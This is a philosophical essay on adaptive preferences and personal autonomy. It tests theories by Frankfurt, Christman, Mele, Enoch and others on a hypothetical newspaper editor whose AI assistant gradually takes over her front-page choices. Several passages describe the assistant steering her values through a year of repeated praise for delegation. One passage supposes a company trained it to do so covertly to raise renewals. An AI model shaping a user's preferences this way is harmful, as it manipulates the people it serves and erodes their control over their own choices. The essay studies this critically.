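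Terlazzo (2018) argues in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?* that the same adaptive preference can be good for a person from one point in time and bad from another, so an objection based on harm may depend on when one asks. Some experiences transform what people care about. After such an experience, the life a person has adapted to may be better for her than the alternative, given who she is now, even though her earlier self might have been better off with a different transformation. Terlazzo argues that this holds on all the most widely defended accounts of well-being.

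By the end of the year in version A, the editor may be content as a manager and would be miserable if she had to choose front pages again. At the start of the year, an arrangement that protected her evenings might have been better for her. Both can be true, but neither shows whether her new preference is her own.

### Building substance into autonomy

Some feminist philosophers think that autonomy itself depends on what a person prefers or what options she has. Natalie Stoljar discusses women who risked pregnancy partly because they accepted that a respectable woman doesn't plan for sex. They had weighed the costs and benefits, so they might pass a test based only on how they reasoned. But Stoljar denies that they chose autonomously, because they had absorbed a false and oppressive norm. On her view, autonomy requires normative competence, the ability to recognise and criticise such norms.

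Marina Oshana holds that autonomy requires real power over one's own life, including an adequate range of options and enough independence from other people's control. On this view, a slave lacks autonomy even if he is content and thought carefully before accepting his position.

The table applies these ideas and the accounts based on central capabilities and basic flourishing to the editor. "Passes" means that her new preference is not faulty under that test.

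| Test | Version A: no time or skill | Version B: constant praise | Version C: her own decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central capabilities | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Basic flourishing | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Normative competence | Passes | Fails if she can no longer question the praise | Passes |
| Real options | Fails for this task | Passes | Passes until her skill fades |

She passes the first two tests in every version because choosing a front page isn't a basic human good. That result is reasonable for theories designed to deal with hunger and violence, and it protects her from needless interference. But the tests could miss a gradual loss. An assistant that took over hundreds of minor decisions might weaken her practical reason, which is on the list, even though no single decision mattered much.

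The normative competence account does best on version B. After a year of hearing that strong leaders know what to let go, the editor may no longer be able to see what is wrong with the idea. But the idea is partly true, because good leaders do delegate, and someone would have to decide when the advice becomes a norm she ought to reject. Stoljar's examples involve sexist norms, which are easier to condemn.

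Under Oshana's approach, the editor in version A clearly loses control over part of her work, because she has no real ability to choose the page. Losing one task might not make her a non-autonomous person, since Oshana is mainly concerned with control over a whole life. The approach misses the problem in version B, where she keeps all her options. It may eventually treat version C like version A, because after five years without practice she can no longer choose a front page well, however carefully she made the original decision.

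These verdicts about autonomy can differ from verdicts about welfare. In version A, the editor might earn more, sleep better and produce a more popular newspaper, yet have less control over her work. On some accounts of autonomy, Vasanti's decision to stay with her husband may have been her own, but the marriage was terrible for her. A pay rise might make up for the editor's loss of enjoyment, but it would not restore her ability to choose.

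### How writers on AI use these arguments

Gabriel draws on Sen to argue against building AI that serves the preferences people reveal in their behaviour. People sometimes prefer things that harm them, and some have malicious preferences about others. People who have adapted to hardship may also want less than they deserve, and an AI that learned from their choices would rely on data that reflects entrenched discrimination. If Jayamma asked an obedient assistant to manage the household budget, it might faithfully put her husband's spending first. This would make the existing arrangement run more smoothly without changing what she wanted.

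As an alternative, Gabriel considers AI that promotes people's objective interests, including health, education, social relationships and autonomy. This idea, which draws heavily on Sen and Nussbaum, would avoid some of the harm. But Gabriel finds it incomplete because it doesn't settle whose interests count or how to weigh one person's interests against another's. Even with a single overseer, an assistant that put her interests above her instructions would no longer be obedient, and it could be wrong about what is good for her.

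Gabriel's argument concerns preferences that hardship has already lowered, while Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, considers preferences that AI itself helps to shape. Ruan imagines an economy in which AI can do much of the cognitive work that people now do for pay. An AI delegate there could pursue a person's stated goal while gradually reducing her capacity to revise it. Ruan therefore counts that capacity as part of what makes an economic arrangement valuable, along with meaningful options, an understanding of the consequences, and the ability to refuse or leave.

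This conceptual argument has no experiments or measure of the capacity, so it doesn't show how often delegates have this effect. Its advantage is that we can ask whether the editor could still come to want to choose front pages, and act on that wish, without deciding whether choosing them is worth wanting. In version A she could change her mind but couldn't act on it well. In version C, where she no longer sees the drafts, a yearly reminder that she made this choice would help her reconsider it without overriding her decision.

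The trainee needs more than a reminder, since she has never made the choice. The newspaper could have her lay out a front page once a month to find out whether she likes it and to build some skill. She might still prefer to leave it to the assistant. But an assistant that only followed her instructions would not suggest the exercise unless she asked, and she would not think to ask.

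## Tests that ask whether a person endorses the preference

Endorsement tests count a preference as a person's own if she accepts it on reflection, whatever the preference is for. They leave her to decide what is worth wanting, unlike tests that need somebody to decide that for other people. This works well in the newspaper editor's case, since nobody has to settle whether a competent adult ought to enjoy choosing front pages. But endorsement tests rely heavily on the editor's judgement, which the assistant has had a year to influence.

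### Wanting to want something

In *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right*, Frankfurt (2005) develops a test he first proposed in 1971. Besides wanting to do things, people want to have some desires and to be rid of others. Frankfurt uses the term "second-order volition" for a person's wish that a particular desire be the one that moves her to act. Her will is free when "what we want is what we want to want". In *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, Peeters (2016) gives the example of Sharon, who enjoys smoking medical marijuana but believes she would be a better mother if she stopped. If she smokes while wanting to be moved by her desire to stop, she acts on a desire she has disowned.

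Frankfurt holds that a desire gives someone a reason to act only if she identifies with it, meaning that she accepts it as an expression of what she really wants. A desire she disowns may remain strong, but it gives her no reason to act on it. His example is a father who has a sudden impulse to shoot the son he loves. Because the father rejects the impulse completely, Frankfurt denies that it gives him even a weak reason to shoot.

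Identifying with a desire usually takes no effort. Frankfurt calls it the default condition, and says people may accept what they find in themselves with approval or "in weary resignation". Most adults would therefore pass the test for most of their desires, which protects them from needless paternalism. If her contentment is sincere, the editor passes in all three versions, because she doesn't want to choose the front page and doesn't wish she wanted to.

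Frankfurt's account of caring could support a stricter test. Someone who cares about a thing wants to go on wanting it and tends to take steps to revive the desire if it fades, whereas someone who merely wants to flick away a crumb wouldn't mind if the desire vanished. At the start of the year the editor probably cared about the front page in this sense. In versions A and B the desire faded and nobody revived it, while in version C she decided to give it up. But Frankfurt wouldn't make her autonomy depend on this difference, because he thinks what counts is a person's present effort to manage herself, "not the story of how we came to be in the situation".

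### What makes the higher desire one's own

In 1975 the philosopher Gary Watson asked why a desire about a desire should count as what the person really wants, when it is only one more desire. If Sharon's wish to smoke needs a second-order desire to make it hers, the second-order desire seems to need a third-order one, and so on without end. Frankfurt had written that a decisive commitment stops the series, but Watson found that arbitrary.

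Frankfurt revised his answer several times. In 1987, as Peeters recounts, he compared reflection to checking arithmetic. A person who has checked a sum could check it again, but she can reasonably stop if she has no doubts and expects the same result. The comparison works only if another check could catch a mistake. Someone who adds the figures again on the same faulty calculator will get the same wrong total. In version B, the editor may ask herself whether she is right to hand over the front page, and judge by her idea of a strong leader, which came from the assistant. She could ask again every week and find no reason to doubt her answer.

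In 1992, Frankfurt answered the regress by appealing to satisfaction, meaning that a person has no inclination to change her state of mind. Satisfaction is not a further desire, so the regress ends there. Peeters objects that satisfaction is too passive for a theory in which people make themselves who they are. It is also a poor safeguard against an assistant, because an influence that removed the editor's interest in the page could also remove her restlessness about losing that interest.

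The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* describes another difficult case, an addict who no longer resists her addiction because she has given up. She has no opposing desire left, but she hardly seems to have made the addiction her own. Frankfurt responded in 1994 by requiring that a person take an active part in accepting her desires. This would make version A doubtful, since the editor never accepted anything and simply stopped wanting the page. But Frankfurt's later remark about weary resignation appears to imply that the addict has made the addiction her own after all.

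J. David Velleman doubts that people reveal a real self when they side with some of their desires against others. He thinks they often mistake a flattering picture of themselves for who they are. His example is Freud's patient the Rat Man, who loved and hated his father, acknowledged only the love, and became ill. Frankfurt replied that identifying with one desire over another, unlike repression, doesn't hide the rejected desire from the person. That reply works for version C, where the editor knows that the front page still attracts her. Velleman's suspicion fits version B better, because the assistant has offered her an attractive picture of a leader who knows what to let go.

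Scanlon noticed that the emphasis of Frankfurt's articles changed over time. In the early ones, Frankfurt asks when a desire belongs to a person, so that others can judge her by it. In the later ones, he is more concerned with an ideal of psychic health. This may explain why his later answers are less useful to someone worried about influence, since inner harmony is good but an assistant might have helped to produce it.

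### When the influence installs the endorsement too

*Carving a Life from Legacy* (Cyr, 2018) adapts a story by the philosopher Alfred Mele. Beth was petty and somewhat cruel at school, but worked for years to become kind. One night a team of psychologists erases her values and implants those of Chuck, who has trained himself to enjoy cruelty without guilt. Beth wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour. The desire surprises her, but when she reflects on it she finds it fits her new values, endorses it without reservation, and kills him. She passes Frankfurt's test, yet many people think she did not act freely.

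Frankfurt accepts the result. In a 2002 reply quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he writes that if a manipulator gives someone a new character, that person is morally responsible for the actions that follow from it. Circumstances beyond our control shape all of us, and he thinks it makes no difference whether they are natural forces or another person's designs.

Cyr defends him by pointing out that nobody chooses the character they start life with. If people can ever act freely, they must at some point act freely from a character they had no control over. So Beth's lack of control over her new character can't by itself make her unfree.

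This is a good argument about children, but Beth already had a character she had worked for, and the psychologists destroyed it. The editor, like Beth, had something to lose, while the trainee who has only ever worked with the assistant is more like Cyr's beginner. Frankfurt's reply is also about moral responsibility, and one could hold Beth responsible for the killing and still think that the psychologists had taken away her control over her life.

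Gerald Dworkin kept the idea of endorsement but added a requirement he called procedural independence. The person must accept her desire, and her acceptance must not result from manipulation, deception or anything else that subverts her ability to reflect. Beth fails this test because the psychologists replaced the values she uses when she reflects. John Christman later developed this procedural answer to the regress into a condition on a preference's history. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) contrasts the procedural answer with the structural one that Frankfurt and Michael Bratman give. Bratman appeals to the policies by which a person organises her life over time, such as always working after dinner.

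With Dworkin's addition, an auditor can read the assistant's messages to the editor instead of relying on her word that she reflected freely. But the auditor needs to know which influences subvert reflection, and a series of cases from the philosopher Derk Pereboom shows how hard that is to decide. In the first, scientists control a man's brain from moment to moment. In the second, they program him at the start of his life. In the third, his community indoctrinates him as a child. In the last, he grows up normally in a world where earlier causes determine everything. Pereboom sees no relevant difference between any case and the next, and concludes that the man is not responsible in any of them. Most people will want to draw a line somewhere in the series, but Dworkin's condition doesn't specify where.

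In version B, a year of praise might count as subverting the editor's reflection if it wore her down, but not if she considered what the assistant told her and found it convincing. Version A is easier to judge, but the result is less satisfactory. The budget meetings took her time and eventually her skill, but they didn't interfere with her ability to reflect, so she passes the test.

### What she would want if she knew more

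An informed-desire test asks what the person would want if she had the relevant facts and thought clearly. One version is Richard Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy, in which the desires that count are those that survive repeated exposure to the facts. Philosophers devised most of these tests to define what is good for a person or rational for her to want. Using them to judge autonomy is a further step, which is reasonable if a desire that depends on ignorance is less fully her own.

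These tests can detect a problem in version A that Frankfurt's and Dworkin's miss. The editor may not realise why she now chooses pages badly, or that the meetings could be moved. If learning this would make her want the page back, her present indifference fails these tests.

The result may depend on how one improves her thinking. *On the limits of idealized values* lists several possibilities, including full access to the facts, vividly imagining them, removing biases, and letting different perspectives argue until they reach a settled view. The editor might still be content after seeing sales figures, while vividly imagining an evening at the layout desk might bring the old feeling back. Somebody has to choose a method, and the person's own endorsement can't be the basis for that choice if it changes with the method.

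Anita Superson argues in *Deformed Desires and Informed Desire Tests* (2005) that information and clear thinking don't remove what feminist philosophers call deformed desires, such as a woman's desire to be servile. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Moral Psychology* (2009), satisfying such desires mostly benefits those whom unjust conditions favour. The standard example, from Thomas Hill, is the Deferential Wife, who ranks her own interests below her husband's. She may know all the facts about her own and other women's marriages and still want to serve him. Superson therefore adds a requirement, inspired by Kant, that a person could rationally adopt the desire while appreciating that she is worth as much as anyone else.

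The addition handles the case of the Deferential Wife by introducing a moral standard, which an endorsement test was meant to avoid. It doesn't change the result for the editor, because letting software choose a front page doesn't imply that she matters less than other people. It might change the result for someone who had come to think her opinions weren't worth voicing compared with the machine's.

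Andrea Westlund applies a different test to the same example, asking whether the person is ready to answer critics, real or imagined, with reasons of her own. The Deferential Wife fails because she can't explain why her husband's wishes come first. A committed anti-feminist who defers to her husband and defends this by citing the Bible can pass, even if her critics reject the defence. An editor in version B who answered every question by repeating the assistant's remarks would fail. But an assistant can also supply good answers, and a fluent editor might pass with arguments she had never considered before someone asked.

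Connie Rosati objects to the ideal of knowing everything. As Norlin (1995) explains in a review, Rosati first argues that what is good for a person must connect with what she cares about. Suppose a woman freely tells her friends their faults. Her fully informed self would need empathy she lacks to understand how this hurts them, and she might not care what such a different person wanted for her.

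Rosati then argues that the fully informed self may be impossible. Choosing between licorice and peach ice cream leaves a person's tastes unchanged, but someone choosing between a life of sympathy for others and a life of obtuseness is also choosing which sensibilities to develop. To appreciate both lives from the inside, the fully informed self would have to change personality so completely that it would have no settled character on which to base a preference between them.

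Norlin thinks Rosati has shown that such an adviser is hard to imagine, but not that it is impossible. He also notes that the objections don't apply to tests that require only the information a person can take in. This weaker standard seems good enough for the editor. She has experienced both choosing front pages and no longer choosing them, so she can compare the two without becoming somebody else. The trainee would find the comparison harder, and a person who had handed over most decisions since childhood might find it almost as hard as Rosati suggests.

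Rosati also complains that these tests tie a person to her current motives when she may be asking what kind of person to become. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, responds by proposing to count the person's ideals among her motives. This is risky for an overseer, because the assistant's praise in version B influences those ideals.

### When the assistant supplies the facts

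An informed-desire test is defined by what a person would want if she really had the facts, so a bad informant can't make the definition wrong. In practice, though, she has to get the facts from somewhere. Suppose the editor in version A asks the assistant whether she should take back the front page. It replies that her last page took 50 minutes, that its own pages take two, and that readers bought as many copies either way. All of this may be true, but it leaves out why she was slow and how much she used to enjoy the work. The assistant need not be hiding anything, since she asked about front pages and that is what it has data on.

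Brandt's method would also be an odd remedy for version B if the same assistant administered it. His ban on value-laden language would rule out the remarks about strong leaders, but the assistant could still tell her every morning how many rival editors delegate their front pages. Repeating that fact would push her in the same direction, just as repeating the praise did.

Lang (2025) adds in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon* that people tend to give machines more authority than they deserve, possibly even about their own values. A user may accept a false claim about herself and then make it true by living accordingly. If the assistant told the editor that she had always been more of a manager, she might believe it and stop looking for contrary evidence.

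She could learn more from her deputy, or from a few free evenings at the layout desk, than from any summary. But better facts can't undo a change in how she weighs them. An editor who has come to regard hands-on work as weakness could learn how much she once loved it and conclude that she used to be weak.

The table gives the verdicts on her new preference when the facts come from a reliable source.

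| Test | Version A: no time or skill | Version B: constant praise | Version C: her own decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt's endorsement | Passes, unless she has to accept the change actively | Passes | Passes |
| Dworkin's independence | Passes | Fails if the praise subverted her reflection | Passes |
| Informed desire | Fails if the facts would revive her interest | Passes if the praise has changed her standards | Passes, unless she misjudged the alternative |
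| Superson's equal worth | Same as informed desire | Same as informed desire | Same as informed desire |
| Westlund's dialogue | Depends on her answers | Fails if she can only repeat the praise | Passes |

Version C does well because the editor consulted people who knew both sides of the choice before asking for help to change. Version B is the hardest case for tests that take her current standards as given, because the more thoroughly she has been influenced, the more easily she passes.

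### Which self to ask

In January the editor would have wanted to keep her love of the front page, but in December she is glad to be free of it. Both answers can be sincere and well informed, and Frankfurt's test gives us no way to choose between them because it applies to only one moment at a time. Favouring the earlier self has its own problems, as the case of Derek the unhappy poet showed.

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences, such as having a first child, teach people what they couldn't have learned any other way and also change what they care about. A person can't know beforehand how much she will value the result, and once she does know, she is judging by different preferences. Paul suggests that she can still choose sensibly by asking whether she wants to find out who she would become. Giving up one task is a much smaller change, although handing over a whole job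 piece by piece might add up to one that large. Even then, Paul's question helps only someone who can ask it in advance, and in versions A and B the editor never faced a choice about whether to become a person who didn't care.

Agnes Callard studies people who are trying to acquire a value, such as someone who takes a music class to learn to love music. According to Lang's account of Callard's book, such a person acts on reasons she only partly understands, because she will understand them fully only once she has changed. She needs teachers and encouragement, but coming to value something is "not work someone can do for or to you".

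Callard's idea of aspiration connects the earlier self to the later one without treating either one's judgment as decisive. If the editor in January was working towards the outlook she has in December, the change was hers. Version C fits this well, because she was trying to find out what was rewarding about training young reporters, even if she may not have known in advance. She was making no similar effort in A or B. As a general requirement, though, aspiration would be too strict, since people also come to love things by accident. A reporter who takes a temporary post on the sports desk and never wants to leave has not obviously lost any autonomy.

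Callard also explains why reflection may fail to settle this. Wanting to hike and wanting to hear a concert on the same day conflict only because there isn't time for both. Other desires oppose each other directly, and a person can't see the point of both at once. The editor in version B may sometimes see choosing the page as her craft and sometimes as a failure to let go. If so, whether she endorses the preference will depend on which view she holds when asked.

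### An adviser that argues back

Lang treats the problem of the two selves as a design question. He imagines a personalised AI adviser that helps someone live better by her own standards. It models both the user as she is and the person she aspires to be, and gives advice meant to narrow the gap. Then she rejects the advice and says she no longer wants to be that person. If the adviser holds to her original values, it could trap her in aspirations she has outgrown, but if it accepts every revision, it would indulge passing moods and excuses.

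She may reject the models because they were wrong all along, because her values have changed, or because she still holds the old values but disowns them now that they are hard to live up to. Lang's example is a vegetarian who has started eating meat and now denies that she ever wanted to give it up. Sincere changes and excuses can sound alike, so he proposes that the adviser find out by reasoning with her. It should point out gaps between the values she has stated, the person she hopes to become and how she behaves. It should also ask what she was thinking when she changed course, and explain its own doubts. A sudden, large and unexplained change calls for more explanation than a small one. If the discussion settles nothing, the adviser leaves its models as they were and waits.

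The editor has to justify only the belief that her values have changed, not the new values themselves. The adviser also can't veto what she does, so it could go on obeying her instructions about the front page while declining to record that she no longer cares about the front page. It would still be obedient in the sense that matters for control, but less agreeable than an assistant that simply updated her profile.

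In versions A and B, such an adviser would probably notice that the editor once called the front page her favourite part of the job and never explained why she stopped choosing it. Asking her in the spring, before her skill had faded, might have been enough. In version C, she could easily explain the change. The proposal is conceptual, and Lang doesn't test whether a real system could tell an excuse from a change of heart. People with little insight into themselves or little patience for long discussions might benefit less from such an adviser, and he leaves their case to further work.

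Lang recognises that an adviser might shape the values it is supposed to track. He suggests that it should stick to neutrally worded factual claims by default, and that users could decide how much influence to allow. After a year with the assistant in version B, an editor might well choose to allow a great deal. The conversation would also need to cover the adviser's own conduct. For example, if the editor explains that strong leaders know what to let go, a useful adviser would tell her how many times it had used that phrase with her.

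## Tests that look at how the preference was formed

Historical tests treat facts about how a preference was formed, such as how often the assistant praised delegation, as decisive. Frankfurt thought such facts irrelevant, and they don't matter to a test based only on whether the editor now endorses her preference. Under a historical test, two people could want the same thing with equal conviction, but only one of them might want it autonomously, because of how each came to want it.

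This approach suits an overseer because even if an assistant has influenced her judgement, it can't change how that happened. The hard part is deciding which ways of forming a preference are bad.

### Whether she would have resisted

The philosopher John Christman published a historical test in 1991. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes its conditions, which make a person autonomous with respect to a desire if:

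1. she didn't resist the desire's development when she attended to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had attended to it;
2. her lack of resistance didn't come from something that inhibits self-reflection; and
3. her reflection is minimally rational and free of self-deception.

People seldom notice their preferences forming, so the test usually depends on what they would have done if they had. Suppose somebody had shown the editor in version B a tally in June of the assistant's remarks about delegation. If she would have told it to stop, her new preference fails the test. Colburn's covertness test is similar but concerns the present. It depends on whether the influence still explains her preference once she knows about it.

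Under the 1991 test, a desire that develops acceptably stays autonomous for as long as it lasts. In *Beyond History*, Weimer (2009) recounts Mele's counterexample. Alice, an addiction specialist, decides after careful thought to become addicted to heroin so that she can study the experience. She later concludes that the experiment is too dangerous, but she can't get rid of the craving. She no longer governs it, even though it developed with her full approval. Mele therefore added the condition that a person must be able to shed a desire whenever she rationally judges it best to do so. In version C, if the editor decides in five years that giving up the front page was a mistake, and finds that her old interest won't come back, her indifference will no longer be autonomous, even though it developed acceptably.

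### Looking back on the whole story

Christman later replaced resistance with alienation in his test. *Autonomous by default* (Quante, 2012) quotes the revised version, which covers a person's basic values and commitments. She is autonomous with respect to a value if she is competent to act on it, can reflect on it critically, and would not be alienated from it after undistorted reflection. That reflection must be lengthy, take place in a variety of conditions, and include an adequate account of how she acquired the value. She would be alienated if she felt and judged that the value had no place in an acceptable story of her life.

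The test allows for mixed feelings, which most people have about most of their values. Quante objects that it is unclear how much alienation it takes to fail. If mild unease is enough, hardly anyone passes, but if only deep alienation counts, the test excludes very little, because Christman associates deep alienation with people who can't present a minimally settled sense of themselves to others. On that second reading, the editor might learn how she lost interest in the front page, resent it for weeks, and still pass because she knows who she is.

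Weimer worries instead that the person reacts with her present mind, so an influence that changed her standards also changed how she will respond to hearing about it. After a year of praise, the editor might look at a list of a thousand remarks and call it good coaching. The ban on distorting factors is meant to deal with this, but it may not cover such mild influences. Christman (2025), in *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, mentions influences that effectively prevent reflection altogether, and finds it unclear whether the usual examples of oppressed people meet that description. An assistant's compliments are much milder than oppression. Christman also concedes, in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, that attention to history may not avoid the problems of tests based on reflection.

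### Values that bypass a person's judgement

Alfred Mele's test depends on how a person acquired their values, not on how they would react. It grew out of cases that compare two people who have the same values but acquired them differently. In one case, Chuck made himself into a killer, while Beth was a kind woman until psychologists gave her Chuck's values overnight. Mele holds Chuck morally responsible for his killings but not Beth for hers. His judgment is about responsibility, but the same kind of case motivates historical tests of autonomy, because if nothing in their present values distinguishes the two people, the difference must lie in their pasts.

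As Weimer sets out the theory, a value is not authentically a person's own if she is under a kind of compulsion to have it. Two conditions are central:

- She acquired the value in a way that bypassed her capacities for control over her mental life, such as the ability to assess her values rationally and revise them.
- As a result, she is practically unable to shed it. Nothing she could voluntarily do would put her in a position to lose it, and nothing else is going to.

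Elsewhere, Mele explains that an unsheddable value is, roughly, one that a person can neither get rid of nor significantly weaken.

Beth meets both conditions. The editor in version B is awake when she hears each remark and could disagree with it. If the remarks worked on her only through repetition, they arguably bypassed her judgement, because she never assessed the repetition. But she could probably reverse the result, since a frank talk with her deputy or a few evenings at the layout desk might revive her interest. In version A her interest faded without her assessing anything, but she could still clear her diary and start practising. So neither version counts as compulsion under Mele's conditions.

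These tests were never meant to catch every loss of autonomy, so passing them is weak evidence that a preference is one's own. But they protect people well from needless paternalism, because someone who wanted to overrule an ordinary user on these grounds would have to show that she could not have changed her mind.

### An injustice in the preference's past

In *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, Enoch (2020) distinguishes two values that are both called autonomy. A person has sovereignty over a matter if she has the last word on it, and non-alienation if her own deep commitments determine how it goes. The two usually go together, but stopping a weak-willed person from giving in to temptation may bring her life closer to her commitments while overriding her sovereignty.

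The distinction fits an obedient AI well. In all three versions, the editor can overrule the assistant on any page, so its obedience protects her sovereignty over the front page almost completely. If she lost anything in versions A and B, it must be non-alienation.

Enoch's main example is a woman in a highly conservative society who starves herself so that her husband and sons can eat more than they need. She approves of this wholeheartedly. Enoch thinks her lack of inner conflict makes her less autonomous, because it shows how deeply the oppression has shaped her. She would count as autonomous under Frankfurt's test and both of Christman's.

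He doesn't blame the content of her preference either. Another woman might make the same sacrifice out of love, in a society that didn't expect it. And if someone used unjust means to give a person better preferences, those preferences still wouldn't be her own. So Enoch looks at how the preference was formed. Every preference has outside causes, but he holds that a preference is not autonomous if unjust conditions shaped it in the appropriate way. Someone who acts on such a preference is like "a pawn in someone else's game". Conditions are unjust in this sense if they violate the person's rights or entitlements.

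The fox in the fable passes the test because nobody has wronged him, although Enoch suspects him of irrationality. But if the fox had been entitled to the grapes and able to reach them, and had stopped wanting them after someone took them away, his new preference would not be autonomous.

"In the appropriate way" is the vaguest part of the account. Suppose a kidnapper locks someone in a room with a piano for years, and she comes to love playing. Her love of the piano is still her own, even though she would never have acquired it without the crime. Enoch admits he can't fully explain why, beyond saying that the injustice as such was incidental to the piano playing. He also treats autonomy as a matter of degree, so a preference is less autonomous if the injustice was more serious or played a larger part relative to other causes.

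A person can also make such a preference her own later, perhaps by understanding where it came from and endorsing it anyway. Enoch adds that her motives for endorsing it probably must not have the same defect. This requirement brings back the regress problem from endorsement tests, because the editor in version B would judge the assistant's praise by an idea of leadership that the praise gave her.

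### Who could have wronged the editor

The injustice is supposed to explain the loss of autonomy, so it can't consist of that same loss. Enoch therefore can't say that the injustice was the compliant assistant changing what its overseer wanted without her consent. There has to be a separate wrong, most likely committed by the people who built or installed the assistant.

Suppose the company that makes the assistant found that customers who delegate more are likelier to renew their subscriptions, so it trained the assistant to praise delegation while advertising it as neutral. Version B would then fail, because the company deceived customers who are entitled to honesty. But perhaps nobody planned the praise, and the assistant learned it because the people who rated its answers during training liked encouragement. The company may have been negligent, if it knew about the praise and did nothing,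 or it may have wronged nobody. Deciding this takes a theory of what AI companies owe their users, and people disagree about that.

In version A the editor gave the instructions herself, but that doesn't automatically clear everyone else. Enoch thinks a preference shaped by injustice still isn't fully autonomous if the person merely helped to cause that injustice. So a company that knew its product eroded people's skills, and hid this, couldn't defend itself by saying that the assistant only did as she asked. But if nobody hid anything and her employer kept its promises, then nobody wronged her, and her preference passes the test.

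So two editors could hear the same remarks every day for a year and receive different verdicts, because one company planned the praise and the other did not. Enoch accepts the same result for the two foxes. This result makes sense if the concern is other people taking control of someone's life, or who owes her compensation. It makes less sense if the question is whether the preference is hers, because the difference may lie entirely in documents she will never see. Enoch doesn't claim that only injustice reduces autonomy. False beliefs and inner conflict can also reduce it, and for AI assistants those may be the more common causes.

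### The upbringing nobody chooses

Suppose the editor came to love front pages because her father brought home three newspapers every evening. She didn't choose that. If an unchosen cause is enough to disqualify a preference, it disqualifies her old love of the job as well as her new indifference to it.

Defenders of historical tests accept that no one creates her own preferences from nothing. Mele therefore distinguishes how a person starts out from what later happens to her. He imagines a being called Diana who knows all the laws of nature in a world where earlier causes determine everything. She assembles an embryo so that the man it becomes, Ernie, will do one particular thing thirty years later. Mele thinks that anyone who believes people can be responsible in such a world should accept that Ernie is responsible too. Like everyone else, Ernie had no say over his starting point. Beth's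 case is different because the psychologists replaced a character she already had. A historical test can therefore set aside where a person's values began and examine what happened once she could assess them.

That is enough for the editor, who had decades of experience before the assistant arrived, but not for the trainee, who has never worked without one. She learned the trade with the assistant, so a test that excuses the effects of upbringing will excuse the assistant's influence on her. This may be the right result, since old editors shaped their apprentices' tastes just as thoroughly. Her preference could still fail Enoch's test, because an upbringing can itself be unjust. If the newspaper promised to teach her layout and gave her the assistant instead, her lack of interest in front pages may partly result from that broken promise.

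### Steps too small to resist

Gradual change is a more serious problem for an overseer. Suppose that each week in version A, the assistant adds another fifteen-minute weekly call to the editor's diary. No single call is worth refusing, but after forty weeks the calls take up ten hours a week.

Christman's 1991 test is whether she would have resisted the process, and the result depends on what counts as the process. She would have accepted all forty calls if she had considered each as it came, but she would have refused the December diary if someone had shown it to her in January. Judging the calls together seems fairer, since it was their combined effect that took up her evenings.

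But someone has to choose when to ask the editor. By June she cares less about the front page, so she gives it less weight in the next decision, and by December she may approve of the whole sequence. Relying only on the view a person held before the change would block changes that people are later glad of, such as the reporter's accidental move to the sports desk. Christman's later test has the editor reflect under a variety of conditions, which guards against relying on a passing mood, but if her preferences have changed completely, the change affects her reflection under all of those conditions.

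Mele's test has a similar problem, because no single remark in version B bypasses her judgement. Enoch's works better, since a company can wrong someone through a pattern, for example by hiding a cumulative effect it knows about. Requiring the assistant to report the running total whenever the calls took another two hours a week would be a partial remedy, because each step would then be large enough to notice. She would have had five occasions to object instead of forty trivial ones.

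### Asking questions instead of steering

A designer could try to improve how preferences form, rather than judge their histories afterwards. *The philosophic turn for AI agents* (Koralus, 2025) starts from a dilemma. People face more decisions than they can handle, so without AI they may lose the ability to act effectively. But if AI frames their choices for them, they may lose their autonomy and end up with "autocomplete for life".

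Koralus's main target is the nudge, which changes how people see a choice without removing any option. For example, an employer nudges staff by enrolling them in a pension plan unless they opt out. He thinks AI would make nudging far more dangerous. If every user gets a different nudge, people can't compare their experiences and object together. People also partly discover what they value by making decisions, so an AI that takes part in most of those decisions could shape the standards they use to judge it. This is a fair description of the editor's year, since choosing pages was one of the ways she found out what mattered to her.

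Koralus proposes that AI agents ask questions instead. For example, someone may believe that knowledge is justified true belief. An agent could ask her whether a man knows the time if he looks at a broken watch at noon, when it happens to show twelve. His belief is true and he has good grounds for it, but most people deny that he knows the time, and give up the definition. Koralus argues that such a change of mind is the person's own, whoever asked the question, because he thinks people aim for judgements that would survive an appropriate range of further questions. He calls this state erotetic equilibrium, and holds that outside influence preserves autonomy if it helps people reach it.

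They don't need to ask all the questions. Someone with a well-stocked fridge can grab dinner without thinking and still eat what she would have chosen after thinking. A banner in a delivery app showing what is popular tends to lead people away from what they would choose on reflection, because a hurried customer may order out of a fear of missing out that she wouldn't stand by if she thought about it.

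Koralus models the assistant on a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure that students face the central questions but doesn't try to convert them. Such an assistant might have asked the editor in the spring, "These calls now run past the page deadline three nights a week. Do you still want to choose the front page on those nights?" Answering would have taken her a few seconds, and the assistant would have carried out either answer, so she would have lost no control. Whatever she said, she would have made a decision, which she never did in version A, and her preference would do better on most of the tests above.

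The proposal is weaker against version B. Koralus grants that questions can be used to manipulate, and that a sophist can resemble a philosopher. An assistant that asked every evening whether this was really the best use of her attention would have the same effect as the praise. Koralus therefore requires the system itself to seek the truth, drawing on the questions that communities of inquirers have come to regard as important. But he concedes that nobody can fully settle which questions are appropriate. Retired editors would choose different questions from management consultants. He would let users choose the communities and control their own systems, which would compete in a market, but users might well prefer systems that ask flattering questions.

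Koralus is also mainly concerned with judgements about what is true or what to do. A love of front pages that fades from disuse isn't a judgement, so in version A the question helps by prompting her to protect her time. Many people also get an assistant to face fewer questions, and they would soon tell it to stop if it asked too many. Koralus argues for the design but doesn't test a system built to it. Still, the case for asking one well-timed question about something a user has called important is strong and doesn't depend on the rest of his theory.

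### Applying the tests to a real overseer

The table gives each test's verdict on the editor's new preference. The last row treats Koralus's equilibrium as if it were a test.

| Test | Version A: no time or skill | Version B: constant praise | Version C: her own decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christman, 1991 | Passes call by call; fails if she would have resisted the total | Fails if she would have objected to the repetition | Passes |
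| Christman, later | Passes unless the full story deeply alienates her | Passes if the praise has changed her standards | Passes |
| Mele | Passes while she could revive her interest | Passes while she could revive her interest | Passes |
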